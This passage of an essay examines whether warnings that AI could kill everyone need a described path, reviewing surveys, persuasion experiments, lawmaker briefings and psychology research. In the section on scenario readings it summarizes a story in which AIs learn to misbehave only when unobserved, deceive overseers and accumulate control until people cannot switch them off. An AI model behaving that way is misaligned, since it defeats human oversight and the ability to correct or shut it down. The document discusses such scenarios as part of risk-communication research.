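The lack of a known mechanism gave physicists good reason to doubt cold fusion even before other laboratories tried the experiment and mostly failed to reproduce it. In March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that a tabletop device was producing more heat than chemical reactions could produce, and they attributed the heat to nuclear fusion. Nobody could explain how atomic nuclei would get close enough to fuse at room temperature. Known fusion reactions generating that much heat would also have released enough neutrons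 to kill anyone nearby.

Deming says a claim to have achieved cold fusion isn't extraordinary just because no one has done it before. It would become extraordinary, on this view, only after a great many identical experiments had failed. But physicists already knew a lot about fusion, and that knowledge applied to new devices too.

Nobody knew the mechanism in either case. Lind's treatment worked when other people tried it, and no well-established finding contradicted it. Others couldn't repeat Fleischmann and Pons's result, and any known mechanism would have left traces that weren't there.

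No trial like Lind's can test the warning about AI, because if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to report the result. Arguments about how it would happen therefore have to supply some of the evidence that Lind got from sick sailors, so a missing path matters more here than it did for scurvy. But nothing as firm as nuclear physics counts against the warning. The equivalent of the missing neutrons would be proof that every path includes a step no AI could take. RAND's researchers looked for something like that on three paths and could not rule out extinction.

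### What both sides would have to agree on

The demand for specifics can be decisive only if both sides agree on which outcome the path is supposed to reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the total probability of an existential outcome into the probability of outcomes that involve a specified catastrophe and the probability of those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. A skeptic who shows that no path leads through the catastrophe has removed only the first part.

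They would also have to agree that a speaker with a sound case could describe a path and would feel free to. Even if speakers without a sound case always declined, a refusal would move the listener in the first example from 10% to below 1% only if speakers with a sound case declined less than about 9% of the time. Anyone who accepts the chess argument or worries about misuse will think they decline much more often than that. How often they decline is probably the largest disagreement between the two sides, and asking for a path again does not help resolve it.

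Before discussing a path, the speaker and the skeptic would need to agree on how capable they will assume the AI is, how much detail is enough, and who will judge the path. Otherwise the skeptic can dismiss any path as science fiction, and if a path fails, the speaker can say it was only an example.

Finally, they would have to agree on how low the probability must go before people can ignore the warning. The philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry complain that in disputes over pseudoscience, each side often just insists that the other has the burden of proof. They think Bayesian decision theory can make the burden of proof more rigorous, because it considers how bad each possible mistake would be as well as how likely it is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats weak evidence as a reason to look for more, for instance through independent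 risk assessments and incident reporting. If the probability of a danger that could kill everyone fell from 10% to 7%, that would hardly change what a government should do about it. A refusal to describe a path is far too weak as evidence to justify lowering the probability from 10% to one in a million, which would change what the government should do.

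## Surveys and experiments on AI warnings

When a speaker doesn't say how AI would kill everyone, listeners may hold the omission against the speaker more or less than the evidence justifies. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives similar people the same warning about AI but tells only some of them how the deaths would happen. Researchers have instead asked people why they reject the warning and measured how far a talk or a short reading changes their minds. Two small studies included a scenario among the readings.

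### The reasons people give

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives. It called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not explain how AI would cause extinction, yet 59% of Americans in one survey agreed with it and 26% disagreed, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023).

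The researchers then asked a new sample to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed. The researchers sorted these people's comments by theme, and one comment could count under several.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
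| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of harm, for instance because it isn't sentient | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The bottom row contains only two people. One didn't understand why AI would want us extinct, or how it could manage that without a body. Another respondent, whose comment was categorized under "control", didn't see why people couldn't just shut off the computer. An account of how AI might kill everyone could answer both respondents.

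The 23.4% who said AI wouldn't cause extinction are harder to interpret, because the theme covers anyone who simply said so. Some may be unable to picture how the deaths would happen. Others may think that an AI would have no reason to kill anyone, or that people who predict the end of the world are always wrong. Rethink Priorities didn't ask a follow-up question, so the comments don't show which of these reasons people had.

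If every "not extinction" comment came from someone who wanted to know how AI could cause extinction, those people would be 23.4% of 31.2%, or about 7% of everyone surveyed. Adding all the comments about control, capability, science fiction and bodies raises the figure to at most 13%. This ceiling is rough, because some people who put other problems first might have ranked AI higher if they had heard how it could kill them, and people don't always know or write down their real reasons. But the most common objection was about priorities, and the sentence prompted it by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

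These comments are from 2023, and some now look outdated. One person wrote that AI couldn't be close to dangerous when Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't take dictation reliably. People who said "not yet" were objecting to the timing, so a story with dates, like AI 2027, would address their objection more directly than an account of how an AI could defeat an army.

Experts also give reasons for doubting AI risk that have little to do with how AI would kill everyone. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and 111 answered. Of these, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On more specific beliefs, 42% agreed that AI scientists better than human ones are too far away to worry about, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own,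 and 35% that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Describing how AI would kill everyone would directly challenge only the last of these beliefs.

Field suspects that many skeptical experts don't know the arguments. Of the respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors), 15% believed we could just switch off a dangerous AI, compared with 41% of the rest. That fits his explanation, but people who are already worried about AI also have more reason to read about supervising it. Only about a tenth of the people he emailed replied, so those who did may not be typical.

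### Scenarios against other readings

The closest thing to a test of a described path is a pilot study by Wilson, who campaigns for public awareness of AI risk. He apparently ran it in early 2025, since he refers to the Chinese AI model DeepSeek and the American data center project Stargate as recent news. He divided 100 Americans among four short readings:

- a summary of experts' worries
- an explanation of why AIs might take their goals too literally and seek power
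- an analogy in which an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company must hire an adult to run it
- a story about people gradually losing control of AI.

In the story, companies train away every kind of misbehavior they can see, and the AIs learn to misbehave only when nobody will catch them. Meanwhile the AIs take over more and more of the work of running companies, governments and armies, until people can no longer switch them off.

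The story raised concern the most, with an average score of 1.88, and the explanation of goals raised it the least, with 1.24. The story also raised support for regulation the most. These results fit the view that describing a path to catastrophe is persuasive, but the differences could be due to chance. If all four readings worked equally well, gaps in concern at least this large would still appear about 18% of the time.

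The study has other weaknesses. Twenty of the 100 people were Wilson's friends and family. He asked people afterwards how the reading had changed their concern, instead of measuring it before and after. Seventy-nine percent said it had gone up, but some may have been telling him what he seemed to want to hear. No group read something unrelated to the danger, so we can't tell how many people would have said this anyway.

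With only 25 people per reading, Wilson was also likely to miss all but a very large difference. Suppose answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 points, so a typical answer is roughly 25 points from the average. Comparing two groups of 25 then gives a good chance of detecting only differences of 20 points or more, and three minutes of reading would hardly ever produce a difference that large.

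Even a clear win for the story would be hard to interpret, because it differs from the other readings in much more than its path. For example, it has a plot and explains why the AIs deceive people. It also ends once the AIs have all the power, without describing how everyone would die. A win would therefore support explaining how an AI could take control, but would not be evidence for or against describing the killing.

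Field also gave each of his experts one of four readings at random. Three were warnings: an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older article by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, and part of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Field chose Aschenbrenner's piece because it describes a vivid scenario set in the near future. The fourth reading, a WIRED news story about blocking malicious uses of AI, doesn't mention extinction.

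The experts rated the same nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more worried on average, but the data were too weak to show that any reading had an effect, or that the vivid scenario did better or worse than the news story. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. The experts found Russell's essay the most convincing.

Some of them explained what they had disliked. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to extending a line on a graph into the future, and one said that if trends could predict the future, he would be "a very rich man". These experts had found a specific step to reject, as critics of AI 2027 did, but their objections were about how fast AI will improve, not what it would do once it was powerful.

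Neither study kept the warning the same while varying only how much the speaker said about how AI would cause a disaster. Field's readings differed in author, subject and decade. If Russell's essay really was more persuasive than Aschenbrenner's, that could be because Russell wrote a well-known AI textbook.

### How far a warning moves people

Leaving out how AI would kill everyone can't reduce belief in a warning by more than a full explanation would have added, so it helps to know how much belief any short argument adds. Short arguments seem to add very little. Two researchers polled about 570 Americans in four rounds for AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024). They asked each person how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or take away most of humanity's power, showed them one of eleven arguments, and asked again.

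In the main round of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. None of the arguments described step by step how AI would kill everyone. If a general argument adds only about a point, a step-by-step account would have to be several times as persuasive to make a noticeable difference.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was presented like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only content was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, yet it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. The estimates may therefore be slightly more informative than the ratings, but the two researchers found both hard to make sense of. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then cut their estimate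 from 26% to 0%. This is a reason to doubt any test of a path that depends on people saying they found it convincing.

People changed their estimates more often when they used a slider than when they typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. They also gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons, perhaps because the buttons included "less than 1%".

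The first round's result is the most useful for anyone deciding whether to describe a path. AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, the average change became positive. The first round was very small, but counterarguments would probably weaken a described path too. A speaker might persuade an audience with a path and then lose them when a biologist explains on television what is wrong with it, whereas a vague warning gives the biologist less to criticize.

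A reader of the post suggested answering each counterargument in turn, and an event at Harvard in March 2026 had a similar format. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people before and after Soares spoke there about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys.

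Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50% to 70%. This was a move of only one range, because people chose from seven ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. They had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably made everyone's estimates higher.

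The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject. This table excludes the one person who had heard nothing about it.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
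| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

None of the ten people who called themselves experts became more worried, and two became less so, but ten people are too few to show that experts tend to become less worried. The simplest explanation of the overall pattern is that newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time. If so, describing how AI would kill everyone would also have the most effect on people who have never heard such an account, and little effect on people who have already read AI 2027.

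The speaker and his questioner wrote the study, and it had no comparison group. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with a title about everyone dying, and some may have raised their estimates out of politeness after meeting the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of this. They don't record whether anyone asked how AI would kill everyone, or how Soares answered. Their only example of Kestin's objections is about AI's goals. He asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The event shows that about an hour of argument can change newcomers' estimates much more than a single paragraph does, even when they hear objections, but not which part of the hour changed them.

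More recently, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether reading descriptions that make AI sound human changes what people think of it. To check that a reading could change anyone's mind in one session, they also gave 100 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about severe dangers. One excerpt compares the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. They analyzed the answers of the 97 people who passed a reading test.

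These readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that safety testing works. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses. The factor in favor of a real change was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether people might lose control of AI, the question closest to a takeover, so the packet made readers gloomier about AI in general without clearly convincing them of this particular danger. The result may have been inconclusive partly because the survey used different questions about control before and after, which makes a small change harder to see.

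Everyone in the Doomsday group read the same packet, so the study didn't test whether a more specific packet would have had a larger effect. The main part of the study is a better model for such a test. In it, 718 people read one of two versions of neutral articles, which had the same content but differed in how human-sounding the language was. The wording made little or no difference to most answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that substance may matter more than style. If they are right, adding an account of how AI would kill everyone could have a larger effect than rewording a warning, because it adds substance.

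### Two meanings of "concrete"

Campaigners are often told to make their warnings more concrete. The best-known evidence for this advice, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), is easy to misread. The study surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to test 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four random messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition. They repeated this 15 times.

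Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people act on dangers that feel "concrete and immediate in their lives".

Trippenbach and colleagues use "concrete" to mean close to daily life, whereas a person who demands specifics usually wants a description of the steps. "AI could take your job" is familiar but doesn't explain how it would happen, while a story about molecular machines might specify every step and still be unlike anything people have experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues give death by nanomachines as an example of a danger too strange for people to relate to, and they think AI 2027 feels unrealistic to the public because most people underestimate exponential growth. On their view, adding detail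 to an extinction warning could make it *less* concrete. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these psychological explanations apply to AI.

The ranking also compares messages only with each other, so it can't show whether the extinction messages would have moved some people to act if shown alone, or whether the messages about jobs would have got anyone to sign. It doesn't measure belief either. Someone might be quite sure that AI could kill everyone but still prefer to sign a petition about children, because they can imagine what a law to protect children would do.

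The messages about weapons of mass destruction, which at least name a means of killing, did better than those about existential risk. This is slight evidence that naming a means helps. But Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the difference to worries about world security at the time, and a weapon in human hands is a different danger from an AI that nobody controls.

They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the 2023 statement came out, but searches for "AI suicide" rose far more in August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death. A description of how AI would kill everyone can't easily affect people as much, because it is only a prediction, while the death had happened. All of this was before September 2026, when Coxon's warning spread widely without such a description or a victim. Public interest in extinction has clearly grown since then, but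 reading a post takes much less effort than signing a petition, so their ranking of what moves people to act might still hold.

### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has briefed British lawmakers since 2024. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) writes that if she simply tells lawmakers that AI poses an extinction risk, they are likely to ask "How so?" She thinks that an adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to answer convincingly, and that a story about an AI escaping would seem abrupt to someone who knows little about how AI works.

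She begins by showing politicians who signed the 2023 statement. She says they scan the page and occasionally remark that even Bill Gates is there. She then explains why the signatories are worried. The names give the politicians a reason to listen to the answer, though they don't answer the question themselves. If a politician suspects technology executives of exaggerating to attract investors, she points to scientists and former employees who have less to gain.

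One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met by May 2025 publicly backed ControlAI's campaign, which mentions extinction but doesn't describe how it would happen. Her update, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers 140 first meetings up to February 2026, by which time more than 100 parliamentarians had signed on. Staffers and members of Parliament had told her at the start that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction". Their mistake is a reason not to trust anyone's guess about what an audience will accept, including the guess that it will insist on hearing how AI would kill everyone.

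The signatures are weaker evidence that lawmakers believed the warning. The campaign statement also asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which a politician might want for other reasons. After the first 40 or 50 signatures, supporters introduced their colleagues, constituents wrote in, and new signatures became much easier to get. Some lawmakers probably signed because they were following people they trusted. García Martínez is reporting on her own campaign, and no similar group of lawmakers heard a different pitch for comparison.

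Her success with famous names seems to contradict AI Impacts' finding that the argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising people's estimates. A reader of the AI Impacts post offered a likely explanation. The argument included experts' estimate of about a 5% chance of extinction, and the median participant had started at 11%, so some people may have lowered their answers to match. The page that García Martínez shows lawmakers, by contrast, lists names but no percentage.

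Lawmakers and staffers also raised questions and doubts that explaining how AI would kill everyone would not have resolved. One lawmaker assumed that a company's board would stop any unacceptably dangerous project. A staffer said that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" Another politician interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Like Forlini, this politician wanted something that people could act on. García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier in meetings.

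García Martínez also gives a practical reason for limiting detail. Lawmakers have to explain their position to voters and colleagues in their own words, and a detailed argument may persuade them in a meeting but be forgotten by the time a journalist calls. She recommends short points they can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built". An account of how AI would kill everyone would be too hard to repeat if it had ten steps, though three might be manageable.

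She advises campaigners to keep about 80% of a pitch the same and experiment with the rest, so they are already testing different versions. They could learn much more by choosing the version at random. With 140 meetings, half including a short account of how AI would kill everyone and half not, they would have a good chance of detecting an effect if the account raised the share of lawmakers who signed from a third to a little over half. They would probably miss a smaller effect, and lawmakers who discussed the pitch with each other would make the comparison less reliable.

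Campaigners in the United States could add more meetings. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, discusses 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023. ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025.

### An experiment that would settle more

An experiment on the general public could detect much smaller effects. Researchers would take one speaker's warning that AI could kill everyone and randomly assign people to hear one of four versions of it.

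| What the speaker adds | What a comparison with the first version would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | |
| A reason for not describing a path | Whether listeners accept the reason or take it as an excuse |
| One example, offered as a minimum | Whether an example makes the danger believable or gives listeners something to reject |
| A full path, from today to the end | How much belief and attention the speaker loses by leaving it out |

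The reason given in the second version could be that the path is unknowable or that the details are dangerous. Listeners may react to these very differently, so a larger study would test them separately. The examples and paths should also vary. If every participant heard about nanotechnology and none believed it, the researchers would learn only that people find nanotechnology implausible. They could write several paths for each version, describing any weapons only in broad terms, and average the results.

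Describing a full path to extinction takes longer than giving a bare warning, and the extra time might itself persuade people. The other groups should therefore spend that extra time on neutral material, such as the history of computing. Attention needs a separate test in which people are free to stop and researchers record when they do, because a long description might convince everyone who finishes it but lose half the audience before the end.

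Before and after the warning, each person would estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone. They would also say whether an AI could do it if it tried, and whether one would ever try. A described path to extinction should mainly change the answer about whether an AI could. If it changed both answers equally, people might just be reacting to a frightening story. Half of each group should then read a skeptic's reply, because AI Impacts' first round suggests that this could reverse the result. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

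The number of people depends on how small an effect the researchers want to find. Suppose estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points and the aim is to detect a difference of 3 points between two groups. The usual formula gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 3² ≈ 1,100

people in each group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. Four groups would need about 4,400 people, which is more than the combined total in all the studies of readings, arguments and messages described above. Detecting a difference of only 1.3 points, the average effect of an argument in the AI Impacts poll, would take about 5,800 people per group.

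Asking for estimates both before and after reduces the number of people needed, because researchers can adjust for each person's first estimate. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.7, about 560 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 3 points. Testing whether a skeptic's reply weakens one version more than another would require more people, because it compares differences between smaller groups.

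The cost would be modest. Wilson paid $125.71 to recruit 80 people for a reading of about three minutes. At that rate, 4,400 people would cost about $7,000. Hou and colleagues paid each person $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average, which would be enough time for a full path and a skeptic's reply. At that rate, 4,400 people would cost about $73,000.

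## Evidence from warnings about other dangers

Nobody has run that experiment on AI warnings, but psychologists have run parts of it on other subjects. In the closest work, two teams tested whether explaining how global warming happens makes people more likely to accept that it is happening.

### Explaining the greenhouse effect

Ranney and Clark (2016), in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, first surveyed 270 visitors to San Diego parks and community college students to find out how many Americans already know how global warming works. Only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat, and none correctly mentioned that the gases absorb light. Yet 80% accepted that the world is warming, and 77% accepted that people are a significant cause. Evidently, most people who believe this warning can't explain how warming happens. Those who knew more were more likely to accept it, but the correlation was only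 0.22, so differences in knowledge accounted for about 5% of the variation in acceptance.

Ranney and Clark then wrote a 400-word explanation of how global warming works, which takes less than two minutes to read. The Earth absorbs visible light from the sun and gives off the energy as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared light, so when people add more of these gases, energy leaves more slowly and the temperature rises.

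In one test on 80 Berkeley students, the average score for understanding rose from 3.8 to 6.5 out of 9. Acceptance of global warming rose much less, from 6.20 to 6.54 on a scale from 1 to 9, and was 6.44 about four days later. A test on 38 people recruited online gave similar results. Acceptance may have risen only a little because most participants already accepted global warming.

Everyone in these tests read the same explanation, so we can't tell whether some other reading would have worked as well. Another of Ranney and Clark's experiments suggests that it might. They asked 38 people to guess seven climate statistics and then showed them the true figures, without explaining the greenhouse effect. Acceptance rose from 6.4 to 6.8, at least as much as it did with the explanation. In a further experiment, a few misleading statistics lowered acceptance.

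The more useful comparison is in *Addressing Global Warming Denialism* (Rotman, Weber and Perkins, 2020), which gave 150 people recruited online a text about either the greenhouse effect or the consequences of global warming. Explaining the greenhouse effect did more to raise belief in global warming, especially among conservatives. In later studies that used videos, the effect lasted and influenced how much people donated. Rotman and colleagues think conservatives found the explanation hard to argue with because even skeptics accept that greenhouse gases trap heat, and because that fact has no obvious political meaning.

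"AI could kill everyone" is a warning about consequences, so this result is the best support from outside AI for the idea that a speaker loses credibility by not explaining how the harm would happen. But the explanation persuaded people partly because it was hard to dispute, and few steps in any path to an AI catastrophe are hard to dispute.

### Asking the skeptic to explain

Someone challenged to say how AI would kill everyone could ask the skeptic in return to explain, step by step, how people would stay in control of a superintelligence. A well-known study seemed to show that this would make the skeptic less certain. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues asked people to explain in detail how political policies work. People found they understood the policies less well than they had thought, and their views became more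 moderate. Asking people to list their reasons for supporting a policy did not have this effect.

Later researchers could not reproduce the change in views. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, tried three times, with 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again said they understood less than they had thought, but they held their positions just as strongly. *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists another failure, by Walker and colleagues in 2023, in which people instead took *more* extreme positions when they put their understanding into words. An MIT thesis, Humiston and Rand (2023), *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, raises the possibility that showing people how little they understand makes them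 harder to persuade.

The question about control is still fair because, as Eva and Hartmann argued, reassurance needs support as much as a warning does. But having to answer it probably won't change the skeptic's mind. Watching the skeptic struggle might affect an audience, but these experiments measured only the views of the people doing the explaining.

### Why added detail can raise or lower belief

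Describing how something could happen can make it seem more likely, even when the description contains no new evidence. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had students imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Students thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win.

Detail can even lead people to break the rules of probability. If A and B are two events, the chance that both happen can't be greater than the chance that A happens:

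P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People who judge the combination more likely commit the *conjunction fallacy*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. In the summer of 1982, they surveyed 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

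By the same rule, "AI kills everyone by 2040" must be at least as likely as "AI agents escape from a laboratory, take over a robot industry and kill everyone by 2040." Anyone who finds the second statement likelier has made a mistake, and each step in a long scenario like AI 2027 can lead readers to make it. But a listener who raises their estimate of the first statement after hearing the second may be reasoning well, because being reminded of a plausible cause is a good reason to reconsider. The forecasters who saw only the suspension may not have thought of an invasion of Poland.

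Tversky and Derek Koehler turned this idea into *support theory* in 1994. They proposed that people judge the probability of a description by comparing how much support comes to mind for it and for its alternative:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Naming the separate ways that an event could happen usually brings more support for it to mind, although the event itself hasn't changed. When Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%.

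Suppose a listener's support is 1 for extinction from AI and 9 for survival, which makes the judged chance of extinction 10%. A speaker then describes three paths to extinction, and the listener gives each a support of 0.6. Support for extinction rises to 1.8, and its judged chance to about 17%. A skeptic can do the same for survival by listing the ways people might notice the danger, shut the AI down or make it safe. If that raises support for survival from 9 to 14, the judged chance of extinction falls to about 11%. The AI Impacts poll found something similar when it printed counterarguments under each argument.

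Tversky and Koehler's students judged each cause of death separately, and the researchers added up the estimates, but someone who hears a list of paths normally forms a single impression of the whole danger. When Steven Sloman and colleagues tested single judgments in 2004, they found that listing typical examples of a category didn't change how likely it seemed, while listing unusual ones made it seem less likely. A speaker who illustrates "AI could kill us in many ways" with three very strange ways might therefore be less convincing than one who gives no examples.

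Asking people to imagine an outcome can also backfire when the outcome is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, a reprint of work from 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read that it caused familiar symptoms such as headaches and aching muscles. Those who imagined these symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the illness than those who only read about them. Other students read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, and trying to imagine those made the illness seem less likely.

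This last result applies best to an unfamiliar AI path. Most people can't picture molecular machines any better than they can picture an inflamed liver, and they may take the difficulty as a sign that the danger isn't real. A path made of familiar events should work more like the headache, because people know what it looks like when a company cuts corners, hackers break into a network or officials rely too heavily on an adviser. This gives some psychological support to Alexander's complaint that the story of Sable is needlessly dramatic. But the familiar steps mostly come early in a path, and a listener who pictures them easily may still have trouble imagining how everyone dies.

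None of this makes a familiar path more probable. A speaker who chooses a path because it is easy to imagine exploits the same weakness that led Carroll's students to expect a win for Carter or Ford, depending on whose victory they had been asked to imagine.

### Secret documents and black boxes

People sometimes give information more weight because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2013) tested this in three experiments about American foreign policy. In the first, according to the press summary *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), 97 people played advisers deciding whether the United States should support certain foreign politicians. Everyone saw one good fact and one bad fact about each politician. Support averaged 3.01 out of 5 when the good fact was described as secret and 2.53 when the bad one was.

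In the second experiment, 56 students read two real government papers from the 1990s about a sale of fighter jets from Belarus to Peru, one by the State Department and the other by the National Security Council. Travers and colleagues told each student that one of the two had been secret. Richey (2013) reports in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* that students rated the quality of the paper described as secret at 7.46 out of 11 on average, and the public one at 6.93.

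That difference is small and may come from only one of the papers. The National Security Council paper scored 8 when students thought it had been secret and 6.89 when they thought it had been public. If the two groups were about the same size, the State Department paper must have scored about 6.9 either way. The third experiment again found an effect, but it also used a National Security Council document.

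Dick Heuer, commenting on Richey's post, asked why anyone should call this a bias, since a classified report might well be more accurate than a newspaper story. His objection is reasonable in ordinary life, where governments classify some information because it is valuable. But the students in the experiment had the whole paper to read, and the label was no evidence of how well its writer had argued.

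The students had read the secret, so they were in the same position as the experts Kaminsky briefed about his internet flaw. A study of blacked-out documents comes closer to the position of a public told "I know how AI could kill everyone but can't tell you." *Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 2,524 Americans on the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800. Investigators concluded that the plane's fuel tank exploded, but some people believe that the US Navy accidentally shot it down and the government covered this up.

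Nyhan and colleagues had one group read government documents that supported the official explanation. A second group read the same text with black boxes added over blank space, so that the government seemed to be hiding something. A third group read old recipes. The researchers counted people as believers if their average answer leaned toward the conspiracy theory.

| What people read | Believers in the conspiracy theory |
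|---|---|
| Complete documents | 18% |
| The same documents with black boxes | 24% |
| Recipes | 26% |

The documents without black boxes clearly reduced belief in the conspiracy, but adding the boxes undid most of that reduction. People who were already prone to conspiracy theories did not react more strongly to the boxes than others. In a second study, Nyhan and colleagues told readers that the government had removed details to protect aviation safety and national security. The boxes still made people more suspicious, but this time even the documents with boxes reduced belief in the conspiracy compared with the recipes.

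So giving a reason for secrecy doesn't remove suspicion, but a partial account with a stated reason can still be more convincing than no account. That favors describing most of a path and openly leaving out the dangerous part over describing none of it. The comparison isn't perfect, because suspicion could make people either less or more afraid of AI. A listener who distrusts an AI campaigner may decide that the missing part doesn't exist, while one who distrusts an AI company may decide that it is hiding something terrible.

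### The color-coded terror alerts

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the White House introduced a terrorism warning scale of five colors, from green for low risk to red for severe risk. In the nine years the scale was used, the national level never went below yellow, the middle color. When it rose to orange, officials often told the public little about who might attack, where or how.

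The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed the system in 2004. Federal agencies and states told it that they wanted more specific information about threats, such as the region, industry or site in danger, and more guidance about what to do. Some had heard about changes in the level from the news before receiving official notice. In 2009 a task force set up by the Secretary of Homeland Security found that the system worked reasonably well for governments and businesses but had lost the public's confidence.

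The department replaced the colors in April 2011. Each new alert was supposed to describe the threat, list steps people could take and expire on a set date. The department issued no alerts for more than four years. In December 2015 it added a third kind of notice, the bulletin, for general dangers that didn't meet the standard for an alert. Officials had found that they often knew enough to be worried but couldn't issue an alert because they didn't have the specifics it required.

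Critics of vague AI warnings can fairly cite the official reviews. But the agencies wanted to know where to put guards, and they could not have learned that from a theory of how terrorists turn plans into attacks. Like Forlini, they wanted information they could act on. We also can't tell how much of the public's distrust came from vagueness. The threat level stayed at yellow or orange for years without another attack on the scale of September 11, and people lose faith in warnings that keep coming when nothing happens, even if the warnings are precise.

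### Applying this to a danger that has never occurred

Describing how AI would kill everyone would probably strengthen a warning less than explaining the greenhouse effect did in the climate studies. Physicists have measured how gases absorb infrared light since the 19th century, so the greenhouse effect is settled science. Ranney and Clark think explaining it is powerful because anyone who denies global warming then has to say how adding more greenhouse gases could make almost no difference if those gases warm the Earth. Someone who denies the danger from AI would have to say how people could keep control of something much smarter than themselves, and skeptics have serious answers to that, such as Lee's point that a superintelligence would still have to run slow experiments.

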